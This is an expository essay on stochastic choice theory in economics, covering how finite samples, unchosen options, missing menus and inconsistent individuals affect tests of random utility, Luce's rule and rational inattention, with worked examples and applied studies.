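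Stochastic choice theory is arguably closer to data than deterministic theory. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* describes deterministic theory as hard to connect to observed choices, whereas an analyst can readily infer a stochastic choice function from repeated choices. But if a person takes tea once in a thousand choices, observing more choices will not reveal whether she found tea acceptable or picked it by mistake. Balakrishnan and colleagues use a cut-off to settle such cases, and even their method starts from exact probabilities before it deals with samples.

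The comparison is less favourable to stochastic theory when we consider how economists test deterministic theory on spending data. Economists following Sydney Afriat's 1967 work treat each purchase as one acceptable bundle among possibly many and never try to construct the full list. Their method therefore works with finite data, but a drawback is that any set of purchases is consistent with a person being indifferent between everything. The parity argument works against a critic who rejects ρ while accepting choice correspondences. A critic who distrusts both can reply that using one idealisation does not justify using the other.

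### How close frequencies come to probabilities

The most practical defence is that sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it is small when there are enough data. This helps only if nearly correct frequencies lead to nearly correct conclusions, and for random utility they do. If the true table lies in the polytope of rationalisable tables that Stoye describes, a large sample will give a table close to the polytope. The polytope is closed (it includes its boundary), so a true table outside it is some positive distance away, and a large enough sample will show this.

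In Condorcet's cycle, the three majorities of two-thirds add up to 2, the most that random utility allows. With 20 choices from each pair, the sum of the three sample frequencies has a standard deviation of 0.18 and exceeds 2 in a little under half of all samples. With 2,000 choices from each pair, it still exceeds 2 nearly half the time, but typically by less than 0.02. Checking whether the frequencies satisfy the condition exactly will therefore keep giving the wrong answer in many samples, but their distance from satisfying it will shrink to zero as the samples grow. If each probability were 0.7, the sum would approach 2.1, and with 2,000 choices per pair the excess of 0.1 would be more than five standard errors. Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye have built a statistical test on this kind of distance.

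The argument assumes that repeated choices are independent. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it 19 times has in effect answered once. Even 20 answers with a pairwise correlation of only 0.1 carry about as much information as seven independent ones. *Is Complexity the Problem?* notes that people's repeated answers to a question may be correlated to varying degrees, and that experimenters who assume independence need to design their studies accordingly.

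The source of the choices must also stay the same. If a person takes coffee with probability 0.8 in the morning and 0.4 in the afternoon, the frequency over equal numbers of morning and afternoon choices converges to 0.6, which is not her probability at either time. This condition is easiest to defend for a population, where the analyst can draw many people at random and ask each once.

Finally, the analyst needs enough observations of every menu, not just many observations overall. With ten alternatives there are 45 pairs. If a person is equally likely to choose either member of every pair and faces each pair 20 times, there is an 85% chance that at least one of the 45 frequencies differs from its probability by 0.25 or more. The data provide no choice frequencies for menus that nobody has faced. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*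 (2020) points out that no test can detect a violation of IIA on a menu that was never observed.

### Where a tiny error changes the answer

Some conclusions depend on tiny differences in probability, so approximate probabilities are not enough to support them. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) ask when a person's random choices could come from indifference alone. They require a ranking, with ties allowed, such that she gives positive probability to all the top-ranked options on each menu and to no others.

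Suppose a person splits her choices evenly between coffee and tea, and evenly between coffee and juice, but always takes tea over juice. When all three are available, she takes coffee half the time and tea half the time. These choices rule out the hypothesis that she randomizes only when indifferent, because she would have to be indifferent between coffee and each of the others while preferring tea to juice. Now suppose she instead takes juice one time in a million when tea is available, both from the pair and from the full menu, a change no realistic experiment could detect. Every option then has a positive probability of being chosen from every menu, so under the same hypothesis she could be indifferent between all three.

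Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge the problem with the example of someone who chooses one option over another 99% of the time. The criterion counts her as possibly indifferent, but they say she more plausibly has a strict preference and occasionally makes a mistake. They treat the criterion as necessary but not sufficient for indifference.

Koopmans and Reiersol observed in 1950 that no sample can test whether a parameter is a rational number, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every value. The same reasoning explains McFadden's point that we cannot use data to distinguish a zero probability from a small positive one, because any table of choice probabilities that contains zeros has tables without zeros arbitrarily close to it. But a single correctly recorded choice of juice is enough to refute the claim that juice has zero probability.

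### Recovering preferences from finite data

Convergence of choice frequencies does not guarantee that an analyst can recover the preferences behind them. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) study an experimenter who asks a subject to choose between pairs of alternatives and wants to learn how the subject ranks all the alternatives, including ones never shown. They note that decision theorists often discuss identification while assuming access to the person's complete preferences, and that little was known about how estimates from finite data behave.

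In their deterministic model, Bob never makes mistakes, and Alice looks for any preference that fits all his answers. Complete indifference always fits, so she has to restrict the preferences she considers. The main restriction is local strictness: whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be alternatives x' and y', very close to x and y, with x' strictly preferred to y'. This excludes regions where Bob is indifferent between everything. Preferences must also be continuous, so that his answer about one pair is informative about nearby pairs. Under these and some technical conditions, if the questions are suitably designed, every sequence of preferences that fits his answers converges to his true preference as the number of questions grows.

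In the statistical model, Alice draws the pairs at random and Bob sometimes errs, but he is always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. Alice picks the preference that conflicts with the fewest of his choices, and this estimate also converges to his true preference. She does not need to know how often he errs.

Suppose Bob's time is worth $12 an hour to him. Alice asks 240 questions of the form "would you pay this much to save an hour?", with prices spread evenly from $0 to $24, and Bob gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time. A value of $12 conflicts with about 48 of his answers. A value of $16 predicts different answers only on the 40 questions with prices between $12 and $16, where it conflicts with about 32 answers instead of 8, for a total of about 72. So Alice's estimate will tend to be close to $12.

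In this model Bob almost never faces the same pair twice, so Alice has no useful estimate of any single choice probability. Her finite data still approach what unlimited data would show, which supports the defenders in one respect. But an analyst who wants only the preference does not need exact probabilities, or even good estimates of them. The method does require that Bob usually chooses what he prefers. If he chose the worse option more than half the time in some part of the range, perhaps because the presentation misled him, Alice would recover the wrong preference there.

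### Theorems that tell experimenters what to record

To test a model, a statistician needs a list of its implications, preferably finite and without redundancy, and exact analysis can supply one. For example, some demand data lump several goods together as the outside option. For such data, Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives*, derive a finite list of inequalities, none of them redundant, that hold exactly when the remaining frequencies are consistent with random utility. They also show that the usual lumping can discard information and lead to wrong conclusions.

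Exact analysis can also show that an experimenter is recording the wrong thing. Suppose a screen shows mostly red or mostly blue dots, each half the time, and a subject wins a prize for naming the majority colour. She answers "red" half the time if she looks carefully and is always right, and also if she never looks and tosses a coin. Even an analyst who knew these choice probabilities exactly could not tell whether she was paying attention.

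Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, therefore assume richer ideal data, the probability of each choice in each state of the world. In the example, these are separate choice probabilities for red and blue screens. Caplin and Dean work out exactly which patterns of mistakes are consistent with a person who weighs the cost of attention against its benefits, whatever that cost is.

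Some patterns are ruled out within a single task. Suppose a correct "red" wins $10 and a correct "blue" wins $30, and the subject is right 70% of the time on each type of screen. When she answers "red", the screen is red with probability 0.7, so she wins $7 on average. Answering "blue" then would win her 0.3 × $30 = $9 on average. She could have switched without looking any harder, so no cost of attention can explain her choices.

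Comparing tasks can reveal other mistakes. Suppose both colours pay the same, and the subject is right 80% of the time for a $5 prize but only 60% of the time for a $20 prize. Her average winnings are $4 and $12, or $16 in all. If she had swapped her levels of attention between the two tasks, she would have averaged $3 and $16, or $19 in all, for the same total effort.

If her accuracy is instead 60% for $5 and 80% for $20, she passes, and her choices bound the cost of attention. The extra 20 points of accuracy would have been worth $1 in the $5 task, where she did without them, and were worth $4 in the $20 task, where she made the effort. The extra accuracy therefore costs her between $1 and $4, and even exact probabilities from these two tasks cannot narrow that range. Sampling error makes both bounds uncertain, since with 50 independent choices in each task, the standard error of the 20-point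 gap is about nine points.

Caplin and Dean also collected such data in the laboratory. In their 2014 working paper of the same title, they found that in simple cases subjects adjusted their attention to the incentives. Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh followed with further experiments in 2023 and, according to *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), found choices broadly consistent with optimal attention without assuming any particular formula for its cost.

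With the same ideal data, researchers can test particular formulas. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, characterise the entropy-based cost that Matějka and McKay used. This cost distinctively implies that a person behaves the same way in any two states that give every option the same payoffs. A subject should therefore be no more accurate when 90 dots in 100 are red than when 51 are, which is implausible. An experimenter can check this prediction without estimating a cost. Caplin and colleagues also propose more general cost functions that allow for several known departures from the formula, including weak responses to incentives.

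A related problem with long menus is that an option may go unchosen because nobody likes it or because nobody noticed it. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports an experiment that varied both the menu and the effort needed to consider the options, to separate the two explanations.

Caplin and Dean's tests require the researcher to know the payoff of every option in every state and what the person believed before she looked. An experimenter can set the prizes and tell subjects how often each state occurs. A researcher studying supermarket shoppers would rarely know either the payoffs or the shoppers' prior beliefs.

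## The case against treating exact choice frequencies as data

Defenders mainly argue that the table of exact choice frequencies shows what an analyst could learn from unlimited data. Critics object that real records are often too far from this ideal for it to be a good guide, because samples are small, some options go unchosen, and most menus never appear. They also object that even exact frequencies can make a population of inconsistent people look consistent.

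### Nobody observes a probability

If a choice probability is like a coin's chance of heads, as Balakrishnan and colleagues say, an analyst cannot check any condition on ρ directly. She can only ask how surprising her counts would be if the condition held. Their two-stage method does this to infer a person's choice correspondence, the set of options the person finds acceptable on each menu, from repeated choices.

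The first stage assumes that the choice probabilities ρ are known. An option counts as acceptable if its probability is at least k times that of the most popular option on the menu, where the analyst picks k between 0 and 1. At k = 1, only the most popular options count. At k = 0, every option with a positive probability counts. On a menu of two options, an acceptable option must have a probability of at least k/(1 + k), which is 0.375 when k = 0.6. They suggest a higher k where people choose under time pressure or with little at stake, since a rare choice is then more likely to be a mistake.

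They derive this rule from four conditions, one of which is a form of IIA. If the odds between an option and the most popular one are the same on a large menu as on the pair, the option must count on both menus or on neither. The rule therefore has trouble with duplicates. Suppose a commuter takes the train 20% of the time and a red bus 80% of the time, and a blue bus then takes half of the red one's trips. The train's probability is still 0.2, but its ratio to the highest probability on the menu rises from 0.25 to 0.5. At k = 0.4, adding a duplicate bus therefore makes the train acceptable.

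Even with exact probabilities, the choice of k can determine whether a person looks rational. In the table for coffee, tea and juice, k = 0.6 makes coffee and tea both acceptable when paired with each other, and juice unacceptable when paired with either. This fits a ranking in which coffee and tea tie for first. At k = 0.4, the minimum probability for an acceptable option in a pair falls to 0.29. Juice is now acceptable when paired with tea, where its probability is 0.33, but not with coffee, where it is 0.25. No ranking fits these choices, because the person would have to be indifferent between coffee and tea, and between tea and juice, but prefer coffee to juice.

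The second stage deals with sampling error. For a pair, the analyst removes an option from the acceptable list only if an option whose true probability was exactly at the minimum would have at most a 5% chance of being chosen that few times. With six choices from a pair, any option the person takes even once stays on the list, whatever k is, because even an option with a true probability of ½ has an 11% chance of being chosen no more than once. With 50 choices and k = 1, an option must be chosen at least 19 times to stay on the list.

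Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for pairs, this list includes every truly acceptable option at least 90% of the time. It often includes others too. If the drinker chooses 20 times from each pair and the analyst sets k at 0.6, there is a better than 70% chance that the analyst will conclude that she finds all three drinks equally good, although her exact probabilities put juice last.

They applied the method to data from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment on transitivity and a later replication, in which 26 subjects in total had each chosen 20 times from each pair of five gambles. They then checked whether each subject's lists fitted a single ranking, with ties allowed.

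| Cut-off k | Minimum probability on a pair | Choices needed out of 20 | Subjects who fit a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any above 0 | 1 | 15 of 26 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 2 | 14 of 26 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 12 of 26 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 5 | 10 of 26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6 | 8 of 26 |

The proportion of consistent subjects ranges from 31% to 58%, depending on k. Some subjects may pass only because the test is lenient, since a subject for whom every option counts as chosen fits a ranking in which everything ties.

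Testing the sample frequencies directly gives different answers for many of the same people. Fourteen subjects' frequencies violated weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that majority choices contain no cycle. At k = 0.3, eight of those fourteen fit a ranking, and six of the other twelve, whose frequencies satisfied it, do not.

Tversky's 1972 experiment also included menus of three. With k = 0.6, three of its eight subjects failed in at least one of three tasks, which were judging dot patterns, picking college applicants and choosing gambles. One of them chose a particular gamble 7 times in 20 from a pair, which was enough to count, but only 2 times in 30 after a third gamble was added to the menu. The second result was just too low, falling exactly on the test's critical value.

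One reply to the charge that probabilities are unobservable comes from McFadden's 1976 survey, where he called them "observable" in the sense that sample frequencies converge on them as repetitions increase. Defenders can add that the two-stage method depends on their approach, because its first stage uses exact probabilities to define what the second stage tests. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to remove ρ from the theory, but it does not help an analyst who has 20 choices per pair, perhaps not independent, and wants to know whether a particular person is consistent.

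The approximation is also worse for some probabilities than for others. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022), which tests whether long menus discourage people from choosing, uses sample frequencies to estimate choice probabilities. Most of its statistical tests are reliable only if these frequencies are not too close to 0 or 1 for the sample size, so the researchers chose a large sample.

### What a zero can mean

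Suppose a person chooses n times between coffee and juice and never takes juice. If her probability of taking juice each time is p, the probability that she never takes it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is above 5% for any p up to about 3/n. Twenty choices without juice are compatible with a p as high as 14%, and 2,000 with a p as high as 0.15%. This upper limit shrinks as the choices accumulate but never reaches zero, which is why McFadden argued that no finite data set can refute positivity.

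His argument makes positivity a safe assumption, but it counts against any theory that draws conclusions from a probability of exactly zero. Under the Luce rule, if the drinker never takes juice when coffee is available, juice must have zero weight, so she can never take it from any menu that offers something she does choose. In *General Luce Model*, Echenique and Saito instead infer that coffee dominates juice, which may still be popular when there is no coffee.

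Suppose a person splits her choices evenly between coffee and tea, and evenly between tea and juice, but never takes juice over coffee. A Luce model that allows one option to dominate another fits these choices if the three drinks have equal weights and coffee dominates juice. If she takes juice over coffee even once in ten thousand times, coffee no longer dominates juice. The ordinary Luce rule must then hold for that pair, and with equal weights it predicts that she takes juice half the time. One choice that most experiments would never record has turned an exact fit into a large error. In Ok and Tserenjigmid's test for indifference, an equally small change turned a failure into a pass.

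Defenders can reply that most of the theory does not depend on exact zeros. Regularity, the Block–Marschak conditions and the triangle inequality all compare sums of probabilities, so raising a zero to one in ten thousand barely changes them. Where a theory does depend on zeros, an analyst can often test an approximate version. Nobody can show that juice has probability zero, but 59 choices without juice are enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that its probability is 5% or more. But someone has to decide how small a probability must be to count as negligible, and such decisions can change the conclusion, as they did for the 26 subjects.

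Theorists can also drop the positivity assumption. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* allows options to have probability zero on some menus, because in practice no one can guarantee that people will choose every option from every menu. An analyst can then apply the theorem to a table of choice frequencies that contains zeros. But the theorem is about probabilities, and an option that went unchosen in 20 trials, or a product that sold nothing in a week, may still have a small positive probability of being chosen.

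### Menus that nobody has faced

The Block–Marschak conditions require certain sums of choice probabilities, with alternating signs, to be nonnegative. Checking them all takes probabilities from every menu, and n alternatives form 2ⁿ − 1 menus, counting those with a single option. With ten alternatives, the sum for one alternative and one pair containing it uses that alternative's probability on all 256 menus that include the pair. An experimenter who has three or more alternatives but offers only pairs cannot calculate any of the sums.

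Records from shops are often worse because, like the café's, they typically do not show which menu each choice came from. Azrieli and Rehbeck observe that the vast majority of theory papers on stochastic choice assume that the data include this information.

When menus are missing, the observed data can satisfy a condition that every way of completing the table would violate. Suppose an experimenter offers only the three possible pairs of coffee, tea and juice, and people choose coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, each 90% of the time. These data cannot violate regularity, because regularity compares a menu with a larger one that contains it. But if all three drinks were offered together, regularity would limit coffee to 10%, its share against juice. It would also limit tea to 10%, its share against coffee, and juice to 10%, its share against tea. The three shares would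 add up to at most 30% instead of the required 100%, so no possible row for the three-drink menu satisfies regularity.

*A Random Attention Model* (2017) gives a similar example for a model in which people notice only some of the options on a menu. The observed choices satisfy the model's condition, but they cannot be extended to a complete set of choice probabilities that fits the model.

More explanations also fit the data when some menus are missing. In the drinks table, all four rows imply that exactly a third of people rank coffee first, tea second and juice last. If the analyst has exact probabilities for the three pairs but not for the full menu, any share from 27% to 52% fits. McFadden's survey discusses bounds of this kind for three alternatives.

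Some theoretical results allow for incomplete data. McFadden and Richter's axiom and the cycle condition for Luce's rule both apply to any collection of menus, and the cycle condition can link choices from menus of different sizes. Kono and colleagues work out which Block–Marschak sums an analyst can still calculate when the choices of some alternatives are missing from the data.

The remaining difficulty is finding a practical test. Turansick (2025) notes that the complete list of inequalities for random utility is known when the analyst observes every menu, but not in general otherwise. His test in effect checks whether the missing rows can be filled in so that the whole table satisfies the inequalities for complete data. In the 90% example they cannot, so random utility fails even though no single row looks wrong.

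If the choice probabilities on the observed menus are exact, a rejection of random utility holds regardless of those on the missing menus. But probabilities that pass the test could still turn out to violate random utility once more menus are observed.

### Inconsistent people in a consistent population

Another objection concerns populations, and it would remain even if the analyst knew the exact probabilities on every menu in the data. The two weekly budgets for apples and bread illustrate it. Apples are more expensive than bread in week 1, while bread is more expensive in week 2. The budget lines cross at four bags of apples and four loaves of bread.

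If she buys more than four bags in week 1, she could have afforded that bundle in week 2 with money left over. Likewise, if she buys more than four loaves in week 2, she could have afforded that bundle in week 1 with money left over. These are the two conflicting segments of the budget lines. She violates the weak axiom of revealed preference if she buys from both segments, but not if she buys from only one or neither.

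Suppose the analyst observes a different group of shoppers each week, drawn from the same population. Kitamura and Stoye show in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) that random utility requires only that the shares of people choosing the two conflicting segments add up to no more than 1. A consistent shopper belongs to at most one of the two shares, so a population of consistent shoppers cannot exceed this total. Conversely, if the shares add up to no more than 1, we can always account for them with consistent shoppers. We assign one group to the first segment, a separate group to the second, and everyone else to neither. (This ignores anyone who buys exactly four of each.)

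Suppose half the shoppers buy from both conflicting segments and half buy from neither. Each segment then has a share of 50%, so the shares sum to exactly 1 and the population passes. Im and Rehbeck (2021), in *Non-rationalizable Individuals, Stochastic Rationalizability, and Sampling*, call this a false acceptance. They prove that a population with these two budgets passes whenever its inconsistent shoppers don't outnumber those who buy from neither segment. A population is certain to fail only if most of its shoppers are inconsistent.

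A model can fit choice frequencies and still misdescribe the people who made the choices. In one example, 10% of the population buys from both segments and 90% from neither, so each segment's share is 10%. A random utility model reproduces these shares with 80% of people buying from neither segment, 10% buying only from the first, and 10% buying only from the second. The model leaves out the inconsistent shoppers, who buy from both segments, and a fifth of its shoppers are of types that do not exist in the population.

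Larger samples do not help detect inconsistent shoppers, and can even make them harder to detect. Im and Rehbeck consider shoppers who each pick a point on each budget line at random, so that a ninth of them are inconsistent. With 10 shoppers sampled each week, the data pass the test 96% of the time. With 50, they pass 99.98% of the time, and with 100 or more the chance of failing is negligible. The true share of each conflicting segment is a third, well within the limit, so the data can fail only through sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

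They also consider a population with equal numbers of four types: inconsistent shoppers, those who buy from neither segment, and two types who buy from just one. This population passes the test 59% of the time with samples of 10 and 51% with samples of 1,000. Even the failures don't show that the test detects inconsistency, because the true shares are 50% and 50%, exactly on the limit. An equal mix of the last two types, who are all consistent, would have the same shares and fail equally often.

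A population in which everyone is inconsistent always fails a test of random utility when there are two budgets, but it can pass when there are more menus. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, prove that choices that fit a random utility model could also have come from a population in which nobody maximises any preference if and only if the preferences in the model are sufficiently uncorrelated.

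With three drinks, there are 24 ways to pick one from each of the four menus that offer at least two. Six of them follow a ranking, and the other 18 violate Sen's alpha. If a population is spread evenly over the six rankings, each drink gets half the choices from every pair that includes it and a third from the full menu. A population spread evenly over the 18 inconsistent patterns produces exactly the same shares.

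We learn more about individuals from a failed test than from a passed one. If 70% of people choose one of two conflicting segments and 60% choose the other, at least 30% must have chosen both. For larger collections of budgets, *A dual approach to nonparametric characterization for random utility models* (2024) shows how to find sets of budgets on which some people must be choosing in cycles. In one of its examples, with three goods and three budgets, the problem appears only when all three budgets are considered together.

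Defenders reply that the random utility model was meant to describe populations. Kitamura and Stoye interpret the distribution of utilities in their application as the distribution of preferences among consumers, and *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* contrasts its focus on the individual with the approach of discrete choice research. A shop forecasting its bread sales at either week's prices does not need to know whether its customers are consistent, since any two populations with the same shares buy the same amounts from each segment.

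This is a fair defence of the model as a summary of demand, but economists also use it to judge whether people are better or worse off. Im and Rehbeck warn that these welfare estimates can be wrong if the analyst infers the proportions of consistent types from data that include inconsistent people's choices. The fitted model assigns everyone a preference, but we cannot tell which bundle the 10% who buy from both segments prefer, so the effect of a price change on their welfare is unclear.

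The objection does not show that the exact-frequency assumption is a mistake. Im and Rehbeck's main results assume that the analyst knows the population's frequencies exactly, which lets them show that more data of the same kind would not help. The data lack a link between one person's choices in the two weeks, as with the shoppers for wine and cheese.

Panel data, which follow the same people over time, supply that link, but the analyst loses it if she only adds up the weekly shares instead of comparing each shopper's two purchases. In the half-and-half population, a random sample of 20 shoppers observed in both weeks would almost certainly include someone who bought from both segments. Sampling different shoppers each week would never prove that such a person exists, however large the samples were.

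## What sampling error does to tests of choice probabilities

An analyst who puts sample frequencies straight into the conditions for Luce's rule or random utility will often reject a theory that is true.

### Exact conditions and finite samples

The problem is worst when the condition is an equality. In the drinks table, the odds of coffee against tea are 3 to 2 with or without juice, as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires. If 100 people choose from the pair and another 100 from the full menu, the two samples will show exactly the same odds in only about one experiment in 500, even though IIA holds. An analyst who insisted on equality would reject IIA almost every time, whether or not it was true.

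Regularity is an inequality, so a sample can satisfy it. The true probabilities satisfy it in every row of the table, which shows how often the sample violates it because coffee's sample frequency is higher on the larger menu.

| True probability, smaller menu | True probability, larger menu | Violations, 100 choices per menu | Violations, 1,000 choices per menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 47% | 49% |
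| 0.55 | 0.50 | 22% | 1% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 7% | almost none |

With 100 choices per menu, the difference between the two frequencies has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so chance often reverses a true gap of 0.05. With 1,000 choices the standard deviation falls to 0.022, and a reversal becomes rare. But if the two probabilities are equal, more data do not make an apparent violation of random utility less likely. The same is true of Condorcet's cycle, which also lies exactly on the limit of what random utility allows. Equal or nearly equal probabilities are common in practice, because random utility implies that adding an option hardly anyone wants, such as the decoys of Huber and colleagues, barely changes the other probabilities.

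Checking many conditions together makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an option's true probability of being chosen is 0.55 before another option is added to the menu and 0.50 after, so regularity holds. If an analyst makes ten separate comparisons like this, with 100 choices per menu, there is a 91% chance that the observed frequencies violate regularity in at least one. With ten alternatives, there are 22,950 possible comparisons of an option's probability before and after another option is added to the menu.

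A statistical test allows for this by rejecting only when the violation is larger than chance would plausibly produce. With 100 choices per menu and probabilities near one half, coffee's frequency must be about 12 percentage points higher on the larger menu before a standard test rejects regularity at the 5% level. The test therefore misses some real violations. If adding an option truly raises coffee's probability from 0.50 to 0.55, the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting the violation, is only 17% with 100 choices per menu and 72% with 1,000.

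Mark Dean, Dilip Ravindran and Jörg Stoye faced the problem of many comparisons in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*. Their 1,832 online subjects chose between a default worth 7 points and options written as sums, such as "four minus two minus one plus seven". One menu contained the default and all 12 other options, and another 78 contained the default and only one or two others. Regularity requires that subjects be no more likely to choose the default from the full menu than from any of the 78 small ones.

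The lowest of 78 sample frequencies is usually below the true probability for its menu. Comparing the full menu only with the small menu where people chose the default least often can therefore show a violation where there is none. If the default had a true probability of one half on every menu, and 185 people chose from each small one, the lowest frequency would typically be about 0.41. The researchers therefore ran a separate test for each small menu and multiplied every p-value by 78 (the Bonferroni correction). A p-value is the probability of a violation at least as large as the observed one if the condition is true. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%.

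People chose the default 22% of the time from the full menu and an average of 71% of the time from the small menus, so comparing averages would not have shown a violation of regularity. Yet on five of the small menus they chose it significantly less often than on the full menu, even after the correction (the smallest corrected p-value was 0.00003). Regularity clearly fails in this experiment, although the researchers deliberately chose a task likely to overwhelm people.

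### The Hausman–McFadden test of IIA

In surveys where few people face the same menu, an analyst cannot compare frequencies across menus. Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden proposed a test for such data in 1984. Suppose travellers choose among car, bus and train, and the analyst estimates a logit model with a single coefficient for cost. She then drops the train, along with everyone who took it, and estimates the coefficient again. Under IIA, the odds of choosing car over bus do not depend on whether the train is available, so both are estimates of the same number and should differ only through sampling error. If people regard the train and the bus as close substitutes, IIA fails, and the two estimates will generally differ even without sampling error.

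Write a for the estimate from all the data, r for the estimate without the train, and V(a) and V(r) for their estimated variances. The test statistic is

H = (r − a)² / (V(r) − V(a)).

To test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the analyst can compute H = (r − a)²/(SE_r² − SE_a²), where a is a coefficient estimated from all the alternatives and r is the same coefficient estimated from a subset of them. The denominator is the variance of r − a. Hausman showed that this variance equals the difference between the estimates' variances when a is the most precise estimate available, as it is if the logit model is correct. Suppose a is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.10, and r is 0.95 with a standard error of 0.15. Then H = 0.25²/(0.15² − 0.10²) = 5. If IIA holds, H exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time in large samples, so the analyst rejects IIA.

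In small samples the denominator can be negative, because it is the difference between two estimated variances. If the standard error of r had been 0.095, H would be about −64, which makes no sense for a squared difference divided by a variance. Hausman and McFadden got negative values and suggested reading them as evidence for IIA. In 2007 Simon Cheng and J. Scott Long simulated the common tests of this kind and found that how often they rejected IIA when it was true depended on the structure of the data. They concluded that tests based on dropping alternatives are unsatisfactory for applied work.

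*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* proves that any test able to detect every kind of violation needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives. An analyst who looks for violations only on certain menus, such as pairs, needs far fewer choices, but she must decide in advance which menus to check.

### Kitamura and Stoye's test of random utility

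In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, Kitamura and Stoye test whether a sample lies further outside the random utility polytope than sampling error alone would explain. They designed the test for spending data in which each period has its own prices and a different sample of households.

1. *Reduce each budget to patches.* The crossing point cuts each budget line into two segments, and all the bundles on a segment have the same relation to the other budget. The analyst therefore needs only the share of shoppers on each segment, or patch. With more budgets and goods there are more patches, but always finitely many.
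2. *List the rational types.* A type picks one patch from each budget. With two budgets of two patches there are four types, and the only irrational one picks both conflicting segments. With three budgets in three goods that cross as much as possible, there are 64 types, of which 25 are rational. The computer builds each type one budget at a time and abandons it as soon as its choices form a cycle.
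3. *Measure the distance from the sample to the nearest mixture of rational types.* Suppose that in samples of 100 shoppers a week, 55% buy from the conflicting segment in the first week and 53% in the second. The two shares add up to 108%, above the limit of 100%. The nearest shares that a mixture of rational types can produce are 51% and 49%. The test statistic is the sample size times the squared distance between the observed and the nearest shares.
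4. *Find a critical value with the bootstrap.* The analyst draws many artificial samples from her own data, with replacement, and calculates the distance for each. She then rejects random utility if the original distance exceeds 95% of the artificial ones.

In the last step, the analyst resamples her own data to estimate how far samples stray from the model when the model is true. Her data violate the model, so she shifts the artificial frequencies to centre on the nearest rationalisable shares. How far samples stray also depends on how many of the model's conditions hold with near equality, which she cannot determine exactly from the data. Kitamura and Stoye therefore give every rational type at least a small weight, which slightly shrinks the set of allowed mixtures. Conditions that hold only narrowly are then treated as equalities, which guards against rejecting the model too often.

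With only two budgets, the procedure tests whether the two shares add up to significantly more than 1. In the example, the standard error of the sum is about 0.07. If the true sum were exactly 1, a sample sum of 1.08 or more would occur about 13% of the time, so the test does not reject random utility.

Kitamura and Stoye checked the power of the test by simulation. They used three budgets and a population whose choices are consistent with random utility on any two of the budgets but not on all three. The test rejected random utility in 33% of samples with 100 choices per budget, 54% with 200, 86% with 500 and 98% with 1,000. For a population exactly on the boundary of the model, it rejected 2.4% of the time with 100 choices per budget and 5.8% with 1,000, close to the intended 5%.

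### British household spending

They then applied the test to 26,341 households in the UK Family Expenditure Survey from 1975 to 1999, all with a car and at least one child. Each year had between 715 and 1,509 households. Because households differ in how much they spend, the researchers estimated what people at each year's median level of spending would buy. They divided spending into three, four or five groups of goods, beginning with food, other nondurables and services, and tested every run of seven consecutive years. With three groups, they also tested runs of eight.

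This gave 75 tests. In 67 of them, no mixture of rational types could produce the estimated shares exactly, so an analyst who treated the estimates as the true probabilities would have rejected random utility. But none of the violations was statistically significant, and the lowest p-value was 0.13.

In the run from 1984 to 1991, for example, two shares that must add up to no more than 1 added up to 1.006. Kitamura and Stoye point out that when prices differ only slightly between two years, the budget lines are slight rotations of each other. If demand changes smoothly with prices, people buy almost the same bundle in both years, and the true shares of the two conflicting patches add up to just under 1. Small errors in the estimates then often push the sum just over 1. This resembles the top row of the regularity table, and with seven or eight crossing budgets there are many chances for it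 to happen.

The result is good evidence that the violations are small, but weaker evidence that the households are consistent. The simulations suggest that the test would usually detect a substantial violation with around a thousand households a year. However, each estimate depends most on households near the median level of spending, so the effective samples are smaller than the totals. In some periods there was also little to test. For 1993 to 1999 with three groups of goods, the seven budgets had only nine patches and three rational types. Only one pair of budgets can have crossed, so the data could violate only one condition. Im and Rehbeck showed that even with a large sample, the test would miss inconsistent shoppers whose shares match those of consistent ones.

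### The same test on other data

The method works for any model that amounts to a list of permitted types, so researchers can test narrower theories by shortening the list. In *Random Rank-Dependent Expected Utility*, Kashaev and Aguiar (2021) tested whether a population of people who each maximise expected utility could have produced the 4,099 choices observed in an online experiment, about 130 for each of 31 menus. The options were five lotteries and a certain payment of 12 tokens. One lottery was an even mixture of two others, and anyone who maximises expected utility must rank the mixture between those two.

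They listed the permitted rankings because checking the known axioms would not have been enough. Suppose p, q and r are lotteries, p′ is a mixture of p and r, and people choose from three pairs. Everyone takes p over q, some take p′ over p, and nobody takes p′ over q. Choices from pairs alone cannot violate regularity, and these three pairs are too few for Gul and Pesendorfer's other main axiom to apply. Yet the choices contradict expected utility. Anyone who prefers p′ to p must prefer r to p. She also prefers p to q, so she must prefer both p and r to q, and therefore p′ to q.

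Kashaev and Aguiar rejected expected utility (p = 0.013) but not rank-dependent utility (p = 0.906), in which people may also distort the probabilities, for example by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. The difference in p-values is weaker evidence for rank-dependent utility than it looks, because every ranking that fits expected utility also fits rank-dependent utility, which therefore can never fit worse.

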